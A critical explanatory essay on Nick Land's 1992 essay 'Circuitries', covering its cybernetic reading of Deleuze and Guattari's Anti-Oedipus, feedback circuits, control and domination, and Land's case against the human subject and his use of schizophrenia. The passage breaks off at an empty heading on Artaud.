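# Nick Land's "Circuitries" (1992) and its cybernetic reading of Deleuze and Guattari

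## What is "Circuitries", and what must a reader know of Anti-Oedipus to follow it?

"Circuitries" is a 1992 essay by the British philosopher Nick Land, then a lecturer at the University of Warwick. It reworks the theory of desire that Deleuze and Guattari (1972) set against Freud's psychoanalysis in *Anti-Oedipus*. By then, Gilles Deleuze was a well-known philosopher in France, and Félix Guattari was a left-wing militant who worked at the psychiatric clinic of La Borde. Land treats their theory as cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate or alter themselves through feedback. He concludes that impersonal circuits, rather than human beings, drive history and thought.

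"Circuitries" first appeared in 1992 in *Pli*, the Warwick journal of philosophy (volume 4, issue 1/2, pages 217 to 235). Joan Broadhurst guest-edited the issue, *Deleuze and the Transcendental Unconscious*, which was largely about Deleuze. Robin Mackay and Ray Brassier reprinted the essay in 2011 in *Fanged Noumena* (pages 289 to 318), a collection of Land's texts from 1987 to 2007. Land also published his only monograph in 1992, *The Thirst for Annihilation*, on the French writer Georges Bataille. Mackay and Brassier describe Land as a lecturer with no academic ambition who provoked his more orthodox colleagues, outraged Marxists in particular, and resigned in 1998.

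Unlike an ordinary journal article, "Circuitries" opens with a poem. A doctor's face drifts in and out of focus, shrinks to a dot and vanishes from the screen, and an announcer apologises for the loss of signal. The lost programme is a home movie of a three-year-old in a cowboy hat, standing in a paddling pool while mummy and daddy smile. The parents dissolve into a pattern of dots, and the programme will not be repeated. By the end the announcer has become cabin crew, thanking passengers for "flying with transnational commodification".

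The prose that follows has thirty-nine numbered notes, of which twenty-four cite *Anti-Oedipus* and eleven cite the French poet and dramatist Antonin Artaud. The quotation and argument are mixed with passages of science fiction, in which a "we" from the future sheds its human skin and shows the electronics underneath. On the last page one of these infiltrators asks how it would feel "to be smuggled back out of the future" in a human disguise so good that even the agent's own software might be part of it. The answer is another question, "Exactly like this?"

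Land begins by arguing that intelligence is migrating from human brains into machines, so it makes little sense to keep thinking of technology as a tool that people pick up. Next he reads Deleuze and Guattari as cyberneticians and sorts feedback into three kinds. He then criticizes the philosophical tradition in which a mind stands over its objects and judges them, and also society, which he says suppresses unconscious production with the help of psychoanalysis. The longest section deals with Artaud and with schizophrenia, which he takes to be far wider than any illness. It leads to the claim that the future already reaches back into the present through feedback circuits. Land explains very little of his vocabulary, most of which comes from *Anti-Oedipus*.

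### Desire and its machines

Freud's Oedipus complex is the child's wish to possess one parent and be rid of the other. Freud came to see it as the core of the unconscious, and his followers found it everywhere. Deleuze and Guattari quote a session in which the analyst Melanie Klein put two toy trains in front of a small boy, Dick, and named them "Daddy-train" and "Dick-train". The boy rolled his train to the window and said "Station". Klein told him that the station was mummy, and that Dick was going into mummy. Deleuze and Guattari object that Klein brought the family into the session herself and left no room for the possibility that the boy simply meant a station. They do not dispute that parents matter to children.

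Deleuze and Guattari also reject Freud's argument that the ban on incest is evidence of an instinct for it, which rests on the anthropologist James Frazer's idea that the law forbids only what people are inclined to do. They reply that a ban can create the wish it forbids. People hear that they must not marry their mothers and conclude that they must have wanted to. Deleuze and Guattari argue that society really represses desire's power to upset an established order, and that the family story diverts attention from this. Their reply defeats the inference from ban to wish, but it leaves open whether children have such wishes anyway. Land's verse about the vanished home movie takes up the same dispute.

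Deleuze and Guattari replace the family drama with *desiring-production*, the view that desire makes and connects things rather than longing for something missing. Philosophers since Plato have mostly treated desire as a wish to acquire what one lacks. They think Kant came closer when he defined desire as a power to cause its objects by representing them, but he let it produce only imaginary objects, and psychoanalysts kept that restriction. Deleuze and Guattari hold instead that whatever desire produces is real, and that what economists call production is the same activity under particular social conditions. Lack still exists in their account, but as a product of social organisation, since a dominant class can organise want in the midst of plenty.

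Deleuze and Guattari hold that desire produces even the most repressive societies, so people who fight for their own servitude are not simply dupes. Following the psychoanalyst Wilhelm Reich, they argue that at a certain point the masses wanted fascism, and that a theory of desire has to explain why.

Deleuze and Guattari use *machine* to mean anything that cuts into a flow and connects it to something else, and they insist that this is not a metaphor. When a baby nurses, the breast produces a flow of milk and the mouth draws some of it off. The mouth also passes milk to the stomach, so it is a cut in relation to the breast and a source in relation to the stomach, and the chain continues to the intestine. Protevi (1999), in an outline of *Anti-Oedipus*, summarizes the two roles as an energy-source machine, which supplies the flow, and an organ-machine, which interrupts it.

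The arrangement does not require a person. Deleuze and Guattari claim that the baby does not yet recognize a mother to whom the breast belongs, and that for the baby there is only a supply of milk, plentiful or scant. They call pieces like the breast partial objects. On this view, the unconscious consists of many such connected processes, which build reality and hide no meanings. This is the *machinic unconscious*, and the question to ask about it is how it works rather than what it means.

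### The three syntheses

Deleuze and Guattari divide the work of the unconscious into three operations, which they call syntheses because each puts things together. The *connective* synthesis joins a flow to whatever cuts it. Its formula is "and then", as when the mouth takes the milk and then the stomach takes it from the mouth. The *disjunctive* synthesis records alternatives. For example, a mouth can feed, breathe, cry or bring the milk back up. Its formula is "either … or … or", where no option permanently rules out the others.

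The *conjunctive* synthesis produces a state of pleasure or suffering, left over from the process, and a subject that claims this state as its own ("So it's me!"). The subject is a by-product with no fixed identity. It changes with every state it passes through and sits at the edge of the machinery, with the machines at the centre. Much of Land's argument against the human subject starts from this point.

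All three syntheses can be misused, and Deleuze and Guattari borrow from Kant to explain how. Kant wanted a test, drawn from the understanding itself, that would separate the legitimate uses of its syntheses from the illegitimate ones that give rise to metaphysics. Deleuze and Guattari want the same kind of test for the unconscious. A legitimate, or *immanent*, use of a synthesis stays within the process, while an illegitimate, or *transcendent*, use refers the process to something that supposedly stands outside and governs it.

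In its transcendent use, the connective synthesis joins whole persons, a child and a mother, rather than a mouth and milk. The breast now belongs to somebody, so the child can lack it. The disjunctive synthesis becomes an exclusive either/or, in which everyone must be parent or child, man or woman, dead or alive, and keep to that position. In the conjunctive synthesis, the shifting "so it's me" becomes fixed as "I am one of us", a member of a race or a nation with enemies outside. In each case society represses the unconscious through the unconscious's own operations, which is how Deleuze and Guattari can say that people desire their own repression.

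Land summarizes the whole scheme in a few lines on page 302. Connection returns to the unconscious as a transcendent object, differentiation as a transcendent partition, and identification as a transcendent identity. He adds that this vice is not limited to philosophers, because society is built on it.

### Society, capital and schizophrenia

Deleuze and Guattari use the term *socius* for the form of society (tribal, despotic or capitalist) that captures desiring-production and seems to be its source. Everything seems to come from the earth in a tribal society, from the ruler's body under a despot, and from capital under capitalism. They take the capitalist case from Marx, who observed that as industry develops, the productive powers of people working together come to look like powers of capital.

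Its counterpart is the *body without organs*, Artaud's phrase, which Deleuze and Guattari use for matter or a body not yet organised into fixed functions. They compare it to an egg, crossed by gradients and thresholds that mark where organs will form. It arises during production, when the machines jam and everything stops for a moment, and it then exists beside the parts as one more part. They warn against imagining it as an original nothingness or a lost whole.

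The socius and the body without organs are hard to separate. Deleuze and Guattari call capital the body without organs of the capitalist, because all production seems to spring from its surface, yet they also say that the body without organs is what remains when a socius has lost its codes and territories. Land mostly contrasts the two, treating the socius as what organises and the body without organs as what escapes organisation.

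Tribal societies control flows with *codes*, which keep different kinds of thing apart. Consumer goods, prestige goods and marriages may each circulate separately, with only indirect ways to exchange one kind for another. Money breaks down these separations because it lets anything be exchanged for anything else, without end. Deleuze and Guattari cite anthropological work on the Tiv of West Africa, where the introduction of money had this effect. They call the loosening of people, goods and desires from fixed codes and places *deterritorialisation*, and their capture in new ones *reterritorialisation*. Capitalism began, they say, when two loosened flows met: money that had become capital, and workers "free" to sell their labour.

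Capitalism depends on loosened flows, so it cannot go back to a code. It runs instead on an *axiomatic*, a set of flexible rules that relate flows of money and labour purely as quantities, regardless of what is being measured. The term comes from mathematics, and it appeals to Deleuze and Guattari because one can always add another axiom. In their example, capitalism continued after the Russian Revolution, adding one axiom for the working class and another for the unions.

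Reterritorialisation is constant. States, nations and families return, often in archaic forms, and central banks restrict purchasing power while finance moves freely. Deleuze and Guattari treat loosening (deterritorialisation) and capture (reterritorialisation) as two sides of one process, and think it may be nearly impossible to tell them apart.

The most confusing term is *schizophrenia*, which as a process means unrestricted desiring-production, with flows that no code or axiom binds, rather than the clinical illness. For Deleuze and Guattari, the withdrawn patient in a hospital is what remains when something halts the process, or when it continues in a void for its own sake. They call the process the absolute limit of capitalism. Capitalism moves towards that limit by loosening flows, and survives only by pushing the limit back with new axioms and territories. They therefore warn that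 it would be a serious error to treat capitalist and schizophrenic flows as the same thing, and this warning bears on everything Land does with the book. Both kinds of flow are decoded, but the axiomatic binds only the capitalist ones.

### Negative and positive feedback

The remaining idea, the feedback loop, comes from engineering. In a feedback loop, the output of a process returns as part of its input. In *negative feedback*, the output reduces the change that produced it. If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room cools to 19, the heating comes on until the room is warm again, then switches off. If somebody opens a window, the heating runs for longer, but the temperature stays around 20. Land calls processes that hold steady in this way *cybernegative*.

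In *positive feedback*, the output increases the change that produced it. When a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, it picks up a faint sound from the speaker, the amplifier makes the sound louder, and the microphone picks it up again. If each trip around the loop makes the signal 50% stronger, ten trips make it more than fifty times as strong, and the sound quickly becomes a howl. Land calls processes that feed on themselves in this way *cyberpositive*. A bank run works the same way, so "positive" here doesn't mean good. The howl soon stops getting louder because the amplifier's power is limited. Land's dispute with the cybernetics of his day is over whether every runaway loop must reach such a limit.

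## How does the essay turn Anti-Oedipus into a theory of feedback circuits?

On page 295 Land quotes Deleuze and Guattari's claim that the general theory of society is "a generalized theory of flux", and adds, "which is to say: cybernetics". He equates the two in half a sentence, but a flow need not involve feedback. Sand running through an hourglass is a flow without feedback, because the sand that has fallen does not affect the sand still to come.

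Land finds the loop he needs in other passages of *Anti-Oedipus*, where production "forms a cycle" and the unconscious reproduces itself through a "cyclical movement". These passages give his reading some support, but in the second Deleuze and Guattari are arguing against the family. They want to make parents' production of children secondary to a cycle in which the unconscious produces itself.

### What makes an assemblage cybernetic

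On page 296, Land defines what makes an assemblage (a set of connected machines, in the broad sense of *Anti-Oedipus*) cybernetic. The more that what goes in programs what comes out, and what comes out programs what goes in next, the more cybernetic the assemblage is. He adds two conditions, "with incomplete closure, and without reciprocity".

A footpath across a field is a simple example of a feedback circuit, though not one of Land's. Walkers follow the worn line because it is the easiest way across, and their feet wear it further. "Program" is a stronger word than "cause" here because each crossing changes how the ground will affect the next walker's route.

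The loop is not completely closed because it runs through things it does not contain. Rain, a new bus stop or a farmer's fence can redirect the path. A sealed loop could only rearrange what it already had. Land writes that the inside "programs its reprogramming through the outside", and he concludes that cybernetics is inseparable from exploration.

Land seems to use "without reciprocity" to mean that the two directions of influence are not symmetrical. Walkers take months to wear a path into grass, for example, while the path guides them at once, and walking backwards along it does not make the grass grow again. Land contrasts such directed material flows with the symmetry of logical relations such as equality (if A equals B, then B equals A), as part of his attack on Kant's theory of judgment.

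The definition is very broad and allows for degrees, so markets, nervous systems and languages all meet it to some extent. Land welcomes this, since he thinks it "impossible to avoid cybernetics". He includes the theorist, whose reflection on the circuit comes late and is itself one of the circuit's effects. But if nearly everything is cybernetic, calling history cybernetic does not show that it is running away in any particular direction. Land also needs to distinguish between kinds of loop.

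### Stabilisation and two kinds of runaway

On page 297 Land distinguishes stabilisation circuits, short-range runaway circuits and long-range runaway circuits. He gives no figures, so the numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose each step in a stabilisation circuit multiplies the deviation from a target by −0.5. A reading that starts 8 too high is next 4 too low, then 2 too high, then 1 too low, as the deviation shrinks toward zero.

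Suppose a short-range runaway starts with a stock of 100 units of some resource. People use 1 unit in the first step and double their use at each step after that. After six steps they have used 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 units. The seventh step needs 64, but only 37 are left. Nothing slows the process before the stock runs short, so the last full step is the largest.

A long-range runaway process changes both the rule it follows and what there is to measure. Early steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, which let miners dig more coal to burn in engines. An observer who plotted gallons of water lifted against the coal within reach could have predicted that this growth would end. A century later, engines were also pulling trains and driving looms, and gallons of water were no longer an adequate measure of the process. No single growth rate covers both periods, because the quantity that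 was growing had changed. In Land's words, such processes design themselves "only in such a way that the self is perpetuated as something redesigned".

Land complains that the cybernetics of his day merged the two kinds of runaway and treated all positive feedback as a brief burst of "quantitative inflation". He blames Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded and named the field, and a "neo-Wienerean" whom a footnote identifies as the philosopher Kenneth Sayre. In *Cybernetics and the Philosophy of Mind* (1976), Sayre calls positive feedback a source of instability, leading "if unchecked to the destruction of the system itself".

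This evidence is rather weak. Sayre's "if unchecked" allows for positive feedback that lasts because something limits it, though he does exclude the lasting, unchecked runaway that Land wants. The one passage Land quotes from Wiener is about the moral position of scientists whose work could serve good or evil, and it does not mention positive feedback.

The field was also wider than Land suggests. León Casero (2021), in *Máquinas no-triviales en sociedades de control*, distinguishes Wiener's "first-order" cybernetics, whose typical devices are the thermostat and the autopilot, from the "second-order" cybernetics that Heinz von Foerster and others were developing in the 1960s and 1970s. Von Foerster studied what he called non-trivial machines. A trivial machine always gives the same output for the same input. A non-trivial machine has an internal state *z*, which each input *x* can change,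 so that the output *y* depends on the machine's history:

y = F(x, z)  
z′ = Z(x, z)

Here *z′* is the state in which the machine meets its next input. Whoever built the machine knows F and Z and can work out what it will do. An outsider has no hope of doing so, because even with only four possible inputs and four possible outputs, there are more than 10^600 machines to choose from. This shows how a machine can change its responses without breaking down, but it is not yet Land's long-range runaway, since F and Z stay fixed and nothing has to grow.

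It also bears on a practical question that Land doesn't answer: how could anyone tell a long-range runaway from a short-range one before the collapse? In the numerical example, an observer at the sixth step can see that use is doubling and the stock is shrinking, but not whether somebody is about to invent a substitute.

It is not enough to see that the process has begun to redesign itself, although that is the obvious sign to look for. A tumour mutates as it grows and can become resistant to drugs, but it still kills the body it depends on. Land half admits that his description is circular, and replies that positive cybernetics must always look like a vicious circle. That may be true of anything that produces itself, but it doesn't give an observer anything to check.

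Land's own examples, which he lists without argument, are Nietzsche's will to power, Freud's death drive and Ilya Prigogine's dissipative structures. The will to power, the idea that living things strive to grow and overcome rather than merely survive, at least fits the pattern, but it is a philosophical thesis, not an observed circuit.

Freud's death drive is an odder choice, because a tendency to return to an inorganic state looks like stabilisation at zero. Land explains the drive better in "Making it with Death" (1993), where he describes it as a tendency of tension to discharge itself, like "a river's search for the sea", rather than a "desire for death". Freud had written that an organism wants to die only in its own way, so it fends off every short cut to death, and Land finds the source of life's creativity in the resulting detours. The death drive in "Circuitries" is "phylogenetic",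 meaning that it works across the history of species, so perhaps the detours escalate in length and complexity.

Prigogine, a physical chemist, studied patterns that last only while energy or matter flows through them. When a cook heats a thin layer of oil from below, small upward movements of warm oil reinforce one another until the whole layer turns over in regular cells. The example supports Land against the crudest version of the view he attacks, that positive feedback can only destroy. But it falls short of the escalation he wants, because the cells settle into a steady pattern and do not redesign themselves.

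Land later dropped the distinction. "Machinic Desire", published the year after "Circuitries", gives only "two basic diagrams": negative feedback, which reterritorialises, and positive feedback, which deterritorialises. *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) again has two circuits, and defines capital by self-amplification alone ("It grows in order to grow"). By the standard of "Circuitries", that description would fit a short-range runaway equally well.

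Triple Ampersand (2025) uses the same pair to describe Land's Human Security System, his name for the institutions and habits that protect human identity, as a negative cybernetics that always works toward balance. This simpler scheme is easier to apply to politics, but it leaves out the question of which runaway processes last.

### Control and domination

Land wants to separate control from domination, although the word "control" normally suggests somebody in charge. The history of the word "cybernetics" offers some support for this. *Cybernetics* (2025), an essay on the history of the field, quotes Wiener's explanation that he took the name from the Greek for "steersman". A steersman watches what the boat does and corrects the rudder, so his own movements depend on the boat's.

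Unlike Wiener's steersman, who presumably has a destination in mind, Land's has none. Land redefines control as "guidance into the unknown", an exploration that nobody manages and that makes laws obsolete as it goes. He calls desiring-production "the impersonal pilot of history". He opposes planning to this kind of control and groups it with tradition and inhibition, because a plan binds the future to what somebody wanted in the past.

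Land describes domination, the relation of master to slave, as what "circuit inefficiency, control malfunction, or stupidity" looks like to those who experience it. A master who only gives orders receives no feedback, so he learns nothing from the results. Land claims that "the efficiency of mastery is its undoing" because the master has to let the results correct his orders to become more effective, and the more he does so, the less he decides the orders himself.

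This argument has some merit, since a manager who sets every price by the sales figures has given up much of their discretion. But efficient feedback does not necessarily bring freedom. A thermostat is an efficient loop that keeps a room at whatever temperature its user chooses. A police state with good informers also gets plenty of feedback, and may use it to keep everybody where they are. Feedback undermines a master only if it can change the goal as well as the means, and Land's own account of stabilisation circuits shows that it often cannot.

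Deleuze and Guattari were warier of cybernetics than Land. According to León Casero, most of their explicit references to it concern societies of control and people's servitude to machines. León Casero thinks this is because they knew only first-order cybernetics, and argues that von Foerster's machines fit the liberating side of their philosophy much better. So one can share Land's hope for a more adventurous cybernetics without agreeing that efficient circuits dissolve power.

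Efficiency is an awkward standard to apply to *Anti-Oedipus*. Deleuze and Guattari claim there that desiring-machines "continually break down as they run", a line quoted in the collection *Alleys of Your Mind*. They see breakdown as part of how such machines work, whereas Land treats malfunction as a sign of domination.

### Is an axiomatic a cybernetic machine?

One sentence in *Anti-Oedipus* seems to rule out Land's reading. On page 251, Deleuze and Guattari write that an axiomatic, the kind of flexible rule system on which capitalism runs, is no simple technical machine, "not even an automatic or cybernetic machine". Land quotes the sentence and calls it "almost Hegelian in its preposterous humanism". He considers Deleuze and Guattari great cyberneticists who have given up the word "cybernetic" to engineers. In his view, an axiomatic is just one component of general cybernetics, and "a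 very trivial one".

Deleuze and Guattari have just argued that capitalism no longer needs people to believe in anything, and no longer marks their bodies as tribal societies did. Technical machines have become parts of the social machine, and people now stand beside them, but the two kinds of machine still differ in nature. The sentence is there to keep readers from concluding that technical machines have simply replaced the social machine.

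Deleuze and Guattari take the comparison from Bourbaki, a group of French mathematicians who published under one name. Bourbaki held that even in mathematics, working with axioms needs "intuitions" that technique can only assist, so it is not a mechanical game played with isolated formulas. Deleuze and Guattari think this is even more true of society. A social axiomatic works only by "grinding, sputtering, and starting up again", so it needs organs that decide, administer and react, chiefly the State. They add that there "has never been a liberal capitalism".

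It is hard to find the humanism in this passage. The organs of decision are offices and bureaucracies, not sovereign human subjects, and people appear on the same page only as quantities of capital or of capacity to work. Land seems to have mistaken a claim about institutions for one about human dignity.

The disagreement is also partly about words. Deleuze and Guattari use "cybernetic machine" to mean a technical device that regulates itself, while Land uses it for any loop that fits his definition, whatever it is made of. If a government grants rights to unions after a wave of strikes, and then faces different strikes because the unions have changed, Land can call the whole process, including the government, a cybernetic circuit. Deleuze and Guattari could accept this usage without changing anything they say about the State.

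Land disagrees with Deleuze and Guattari mainly about whether the regulators are dispensable. Deleuze and Guattari think they are not, because capitalism survives only by holding schizophrenia back. On page 246 they write that schizophrenia "is not the identity of capitalism" but its difference and its death. Land turns this difference in kind into a difference of degree. He writes on page 305 that capitalism and schizophrenia "name the same desocialization process from the inside and the outside", and later calls capital "underdeveloped schizophrenia".

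Land's reading has some support in the text, since page 246 also describes schizophrenia as the conclusion of capitalism's "deepest tendency". But on the same page Deleuze and Guattari deny that the loosening of flows can be separated from the axioms that bind them, even as two successive phases. If they are right, capital's positive and negative feedback are one operation, and nobody can keep the first and discard the second. Land answers with a forecast that the axiomatic will come to look like the "primitive trigger" of a machinery that has left biology behind. He might be right about the future, but the forecast does not show that capital could run without the State, and it is not the argument of *Anti-Oedipus*.

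### Selective reading and the warnings of 1980

Tuomas (2022), in *Akseleracijos ekstazė*, a Lithuanian article on Land's idea of capital, accepts that deterritorialisation resembles positive feedback and reterritorialisation negative feedback, and thinks this is probably the clearest link between Deleuze and Guattari and cybernetics. But he objects that Land reads them selectively and fixes on deterritorialisation. He cites Land's editors, Mackay and Brassier, who find the interpretation penetrating but tendentious. He also thinks Land reverses Deleuze and Guattari's politics by replacing groups of people who free themselves from the structures of capital with capital that frees itself from control.

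"Circuitries" mentions reterritorialisation, for instance where Land accuses psychoanalysis of turning loosened flows back into accumulation. But he treats reterritorialisation as an obstacle that deterritorialisation will overcome, while Deleuze and Guattari treat it as half of how capitalism works.

Compact's *The Dialectic of Dark Enlightenment* describes the difference more starkly, claiming that Land denies any deterritorialisation beyond the logic of capital. This reading fits his 2017 text better than "Circuitries", where a universal schizophrenia still extends far beyond capitalism.

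Overy (2015), in *The genealogy of Nick Land's anti-anthropocentric philosophy*, describes Land as importing Deleuze and Guattari's concepts of drive and desire like a modular "plug in", as if nobody had ever disputed them. The publisher's description of Vincent Lê's *Unknown Lands* (2025), a guide to Land's thought, uses the friendlier word "remixing". Either term suits "Circuitries" better than "commentary". A philosopher may take what he needs from a book, so Land's fidelity to Deleuze and Guattari matters mainly because he claims to be more consistent than they are and scolds them for holding back.

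They held back further in *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980), the sequel to *Anti-Oedipus*, where they warn against too quickly dismantling the "strata", the layers of organisation that make up bodies and societies. Land quotes three warnings from successive pages. One does not reach the body without organs "by wildly destratifying". Throwing the strata into "demented or suicidal collapse" brings them back down heavier than before. And a body without organs that shatters every stratum at once becomes a body of nothingness, whose only outcome is death.

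Nazism was the case that worried Deleuze and Guattari. In 1972 they treated fascism as a desire for order. By 1980, partly influenced by the French theorist Paul Virilio, they saw Nazism as suicidal, a war machine that would keep going even if that meant destroying its own servants.

Land replies in "Making it with Death" that these warnings restore the father's authority. He parodies them as "if you don't obey daddy you'll become a Nazi", and thinks that once people believe their desires lead to genocide, they will accept any moralism that promises to suppress desire. He thinks a politics that polices itself this way is no longer schizoanalysis (Deleuze and Guattari's alternative to psychoanalysis).

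Land also denies that Nazism had anything to do with letting go. His mock instructions for becoming a Nazi include seeing conspiracies wherever there is chance, worshipping the great individual, longing for racially pure peasants on the same patch of earth, and keeping women at home. All of this takes effort, and he calls Nazism "the pure politics of effort". He describes revolution, by contrast, as "not a duty, but surrender".

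The essay's account of Nazism is persuasive as a description of what the Nazis admired, and it weakens the idea that they had loosened up too much. It is less effective against what Deleuze and Guattari feared, because a movement can be obsessed with order and still destroy itself and everyone under it. An account of Nazism also doesn't settle whether some other rapid dismantling might end in collapse, or in a harsher order than the one it removed.

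Land's own theory gave him a way to take that worry seriously. In the terms of "Circuitries", the warnings of 1980 are that some escapes from order are short-range runaways, which burn out or provoke a crackdown. Land had insisted on distinguishing these from other runaways a year before he wrote "Making it with Death". Since he offers no way to know in advance which kind of runaway one is in, caution looks like a reasonable response to his theory, and he would need more than the charge of obeying daddy to dismiss it.

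## Why does the essay reject the human subject?

Philosophers use "the subject" to mean whoever knows and acts, as opposed to the objects known and acted on. Land wants to get rid of it. He gives four arguments, which concern where thinking happens, what guides history, Kant's theory of judgment and the social purpose of individuals. He runs them together so fast that they can look like one argument, but they vary a good deal in quality.

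Land also slides between claiming that human beings do not steer history, or even their own thinking, and claiming that they should not. The two claims need separating, because this lack of control could be real and also a disaster.

### Thinking and steering

On page 293 of "Circuitries", Land writes that "technics is increasingly thinking about itself", where "technics" means technology as a whole. He expects intelligence to move from the brain to software, just as capitalism moved labour into the cities and made it more abstract as machines developed. He says brains are to thinking what medieval villages were to engineering, "cramped and parochial places to be".

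Land also explains why people came to see technology as a tool. Machines take over the work of the cerebral cortex late, after most other work, so for a long time it seemed that humans had the ideas and technology carried them out. This is the best part of the argument, because it would account for the appeal of that view even if the view were false.

Land asserts the rest without argument. Even if the forecast is right, it doesn't get rid of the subject, since an engineer who moved from the village to the city was still an engineer. If thinking moves into machines, perhaps the machines become subjects. Land mocks people who protest that humans "are being treated as things", calling their protest a "Cartesian howl", after Descartes, who made the thinking self the foundation of knowledge. But the protest is about how people ought to treat one another, and it would still be valid even if software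 could think better than everyone.

Land also needs the premise that thinking never belonged to a subject. He borrows it from *Anti-Oedipus*, where the subject is a by-product of desiring-production, and adds that reflection is "always very late, derivative". He also writes that "we are doing things *before* they make sense" (p. 297).

Reflection does sometimes come after the action. A driver brakes for a child who has run into the road, and only afterwards realises what she has done. Her reflection comes too late to affect the braking, but it makes her drive more slowly past the school the next day. Land defines a cybernetic circuit as one whose outputs return as inputs, so he in particular shouldn't conclude that reflection has no effect just because it comes late.

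The argument supports a more modest conclusion, that the subject is one part of the loop and does not command it from outside. "Machinic Desire" comes close to this when Land calls the human subject "a machine part". A part can still matter a great deal, as a thermostat does in a heating system.

Land also claims that "whatever we do will be what made us have to do it". On this view, the circuit makes people act as they do, whether they let a technology run or ban it. No action could count against this claim, so it is no evidence that people don't steer technology.

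### Judgment without a judge

The third argument is about Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, who held that experience combines material from the senses with rules that the mind brings to it. Suppose somebody sees the sun shine on a stone and then feels that the stone is warm. She senses one thing and then the other, but to judge that the sun *warmed* the stone, she has to apply the concept of a cause.

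Kant called the study of such conditions of experience "transcendental". He called his project "critique" because he also used it to determine where the rules stop giving knowledge. These rules hold for things as they appear to human beings, but nobody can use them to prove the soul is immortal or to learn what things are like in themselves.

Land objects that this kind of judgment is "linear", meaning that the mind applies its rule to the object without the object affecting the rule. In a circuit, the result feeds back and changes whatever produced it, so nobody outside the circuit has to make the decisions.

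Ants offer an example, though Land doesn't use it. They lay a scent as they walk. When a colony finds two routes to the same food, the ants on the shorter route get back sooner, so the scent builds up faster there and draws more ants, which lay more scent. Before long most of the colony uses the shorter route, although no ant has compared the two.

This helps explain Land's slogan on page 300, "cybernetics is the reality of critique". Kant compared critique to a court that decides which claims reason is entitled to make. Land thinks the real testing happens in material processes, which break up whatever cannot withstand them. The power loom, for example, can end a weavers' guild's monopoly without anyone arguing that the guild has no right to it. Mackay and Brassier (2011) write in their *Editors' Introduction* to *Fanged Noumena* that Land sees capitalism as automated critique, "stripped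 of all philosophical subjectivity".

"Circuitries" mostly asserts this position, and Land argues for it a year later in "Machinic Desire". Kant asked whether the mind was using its rules properly but not what had produced them, which left their origin "miraculous". Land follows Schopenhauer and Nietzsche in suspecting a leftover belief in the soul behind this omission. If the rules have an origin, something produced the mind that applies them. Land proposes that it was the machinic unconscious, which makes thought "something that matter can do".

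Land argues that the subject Kant treats as a judge was itself produced by processes that involve no judging. This is a fair challenge to Kant, and the only one of the four arguments that Land really develops. But the origin of a rule does not settle whether the rule is sound. Evolution presumably gave people the ability to count, and seven and five still make twelve. Similarly, the loom did not prove that the guild was wrong. A Kantian can also reply that "the unconscious produces the subject" already uses the concept of a cause, so Land has to rely on one of the mind's rules to explain those rules.

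Ray Brassier, Land's co-editor, made a related point in a 2010 talk that Overy quotes. If nothing is given and everything is produced, as Land insists, then the machinic unconscious isn't given either, and Brassier asks how anyone could "access" it. The French philosopher Henri Bergson could appeal to intuition, a direct grasp of reality beneath concepts. Land has ruled this out because he doesn't want lived experience to be the foundation.

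Overy replies that Land's theory should be judged by its predictions, not by whether its concepts match reality in the way metaphysicians want. But somebody has to judge whether a prediction came true. Overy also concedes that events are behind the schedule in Land's later essay "Meltdown", whose countdown ended in 2011.

### The individual as a defence

Land calls individuality "immuno-political". An immune system distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign ones, which it attacks. He thinks a person with a fixed identity treats desire in a similar way, on society's behalf. He traces this to the earliest social restrictions on desiring-production rather than to capitalism, and writes, "This repression is social history" (p. 302).

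"Machinic Desire" describes a series of defences that runs from public institutions through the family to the self, all governed by the law that "the outside must pass by way of the inside". Under this law, an impersonal urge to dissolve the defences has to be expressed as an individual's private wish about his mother and father. Land says psychoanalysts help maintain these defences. He credits them with discovering that the unconscious is impersonal, but complains that they then fitted it back into society and kept repeating "of course we have to be repressed".

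Land takes nearly all of this from *Anti-Oedipus*, and it fits badly with the idea of the subject as a latecomer, because a defence that has held back desire for the whole of history has had a large effect. He could answer that no individual runs the defence, just as no cell runs the immune system. That would make the two arguments consistent, but it wouldn't make the defence a bad thing, since people whose immune systems fail can die of infections that others hardly notice.

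Land therefore needs a reason for wanting the defence to fail, but he mostly supplies adjectives, calling human brains "cramped" and sanity "constrictive". On page 300 he declares that "we no longer judge at all, we function", yet his next sentence judges humanity by likening it to "a loathsome dream". None of the four arguments supports this language. Telling people not to steer is pointless if they cannot do it, and if they can, the descriptive claim needs correcting before anyone draws advice from it.

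### Schizophrenia and the hospital

Land comes closest to arguing that we should welcome the end of the subject when he presents schizophrenia as an escape. He raises objections to this himself, but mocks them as "stupid questions" (p. 305), including whether he is using the word properly, whether he feels guilty about "playing about with so much suffering", and whether he should leave such words to the "psychocops". He would rather ask where schizophrenia comes from and why only outsiders ever describe it.

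Land argues that schizophrenia is a process of unrestricted desiring-production, older than life, and not a property of schizophrenics. He calls clinical patients "medical products" devastated by the hospital. In his view, psychiatry knows only captive schizophrenia because psychiatrists observe these patients in captivity.

According to Land, psychoanalysis depends on transference, in which patients direct at the analyst feelings they first had towards their parents. Schizophrenics refuse to take part, so analysts give up on them. Other doctors then use surgery, electric shocks and drugs on these patients, whom Land calls prisoners of war "from the future".

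The point about captivity has some merit. Long confinement can make people withdrawn, and a doctor who sees only confined patients may mistake the effects of the ward for those of the illness. But people usually enter a hospital because they already have symptoms, such as hearing voices or believing that the neighbours are poisoning their food, and the hospital cannot have caused those.

Land concedes on page 308 that researchers may find genetic and biochemical "bases" for schizophrenia, but replies that "conditions of reality are not reducible to conditions of encounter". Sailors need a ship to reach an island, but the ship doesn't explain why the island is there. This reply protects the universal process from clinical evidence, but it doesn't support his claim that the hospital made the patient, which was his answer to the objection. By page 315 he treats any cause a doctor might find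 as a "sub-program" of influences from the future, so no discovery could count as evidence against his account.

Land also seems to me to have answered a different question from the one he was asked. If hospitals devastate their patients, the patients have more to complain about, and a philosopher has more reason to be careful about using their name. He could have argued for opening the wards, but he asks for nothing on the patients' behalf.

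If Land's "schizophrenia" is connected to the illness, then what patients go through is evidence about the process, and the misery he jokes about has to count along with the escape. He could have said that the word is a technical term with no connection to the illness, but then he could just as well have used "desiring-production", and the prisoners of war, the straitjackets and the "broken explorers" thrown to the dogs would be decoration.

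### Artaud's late texts

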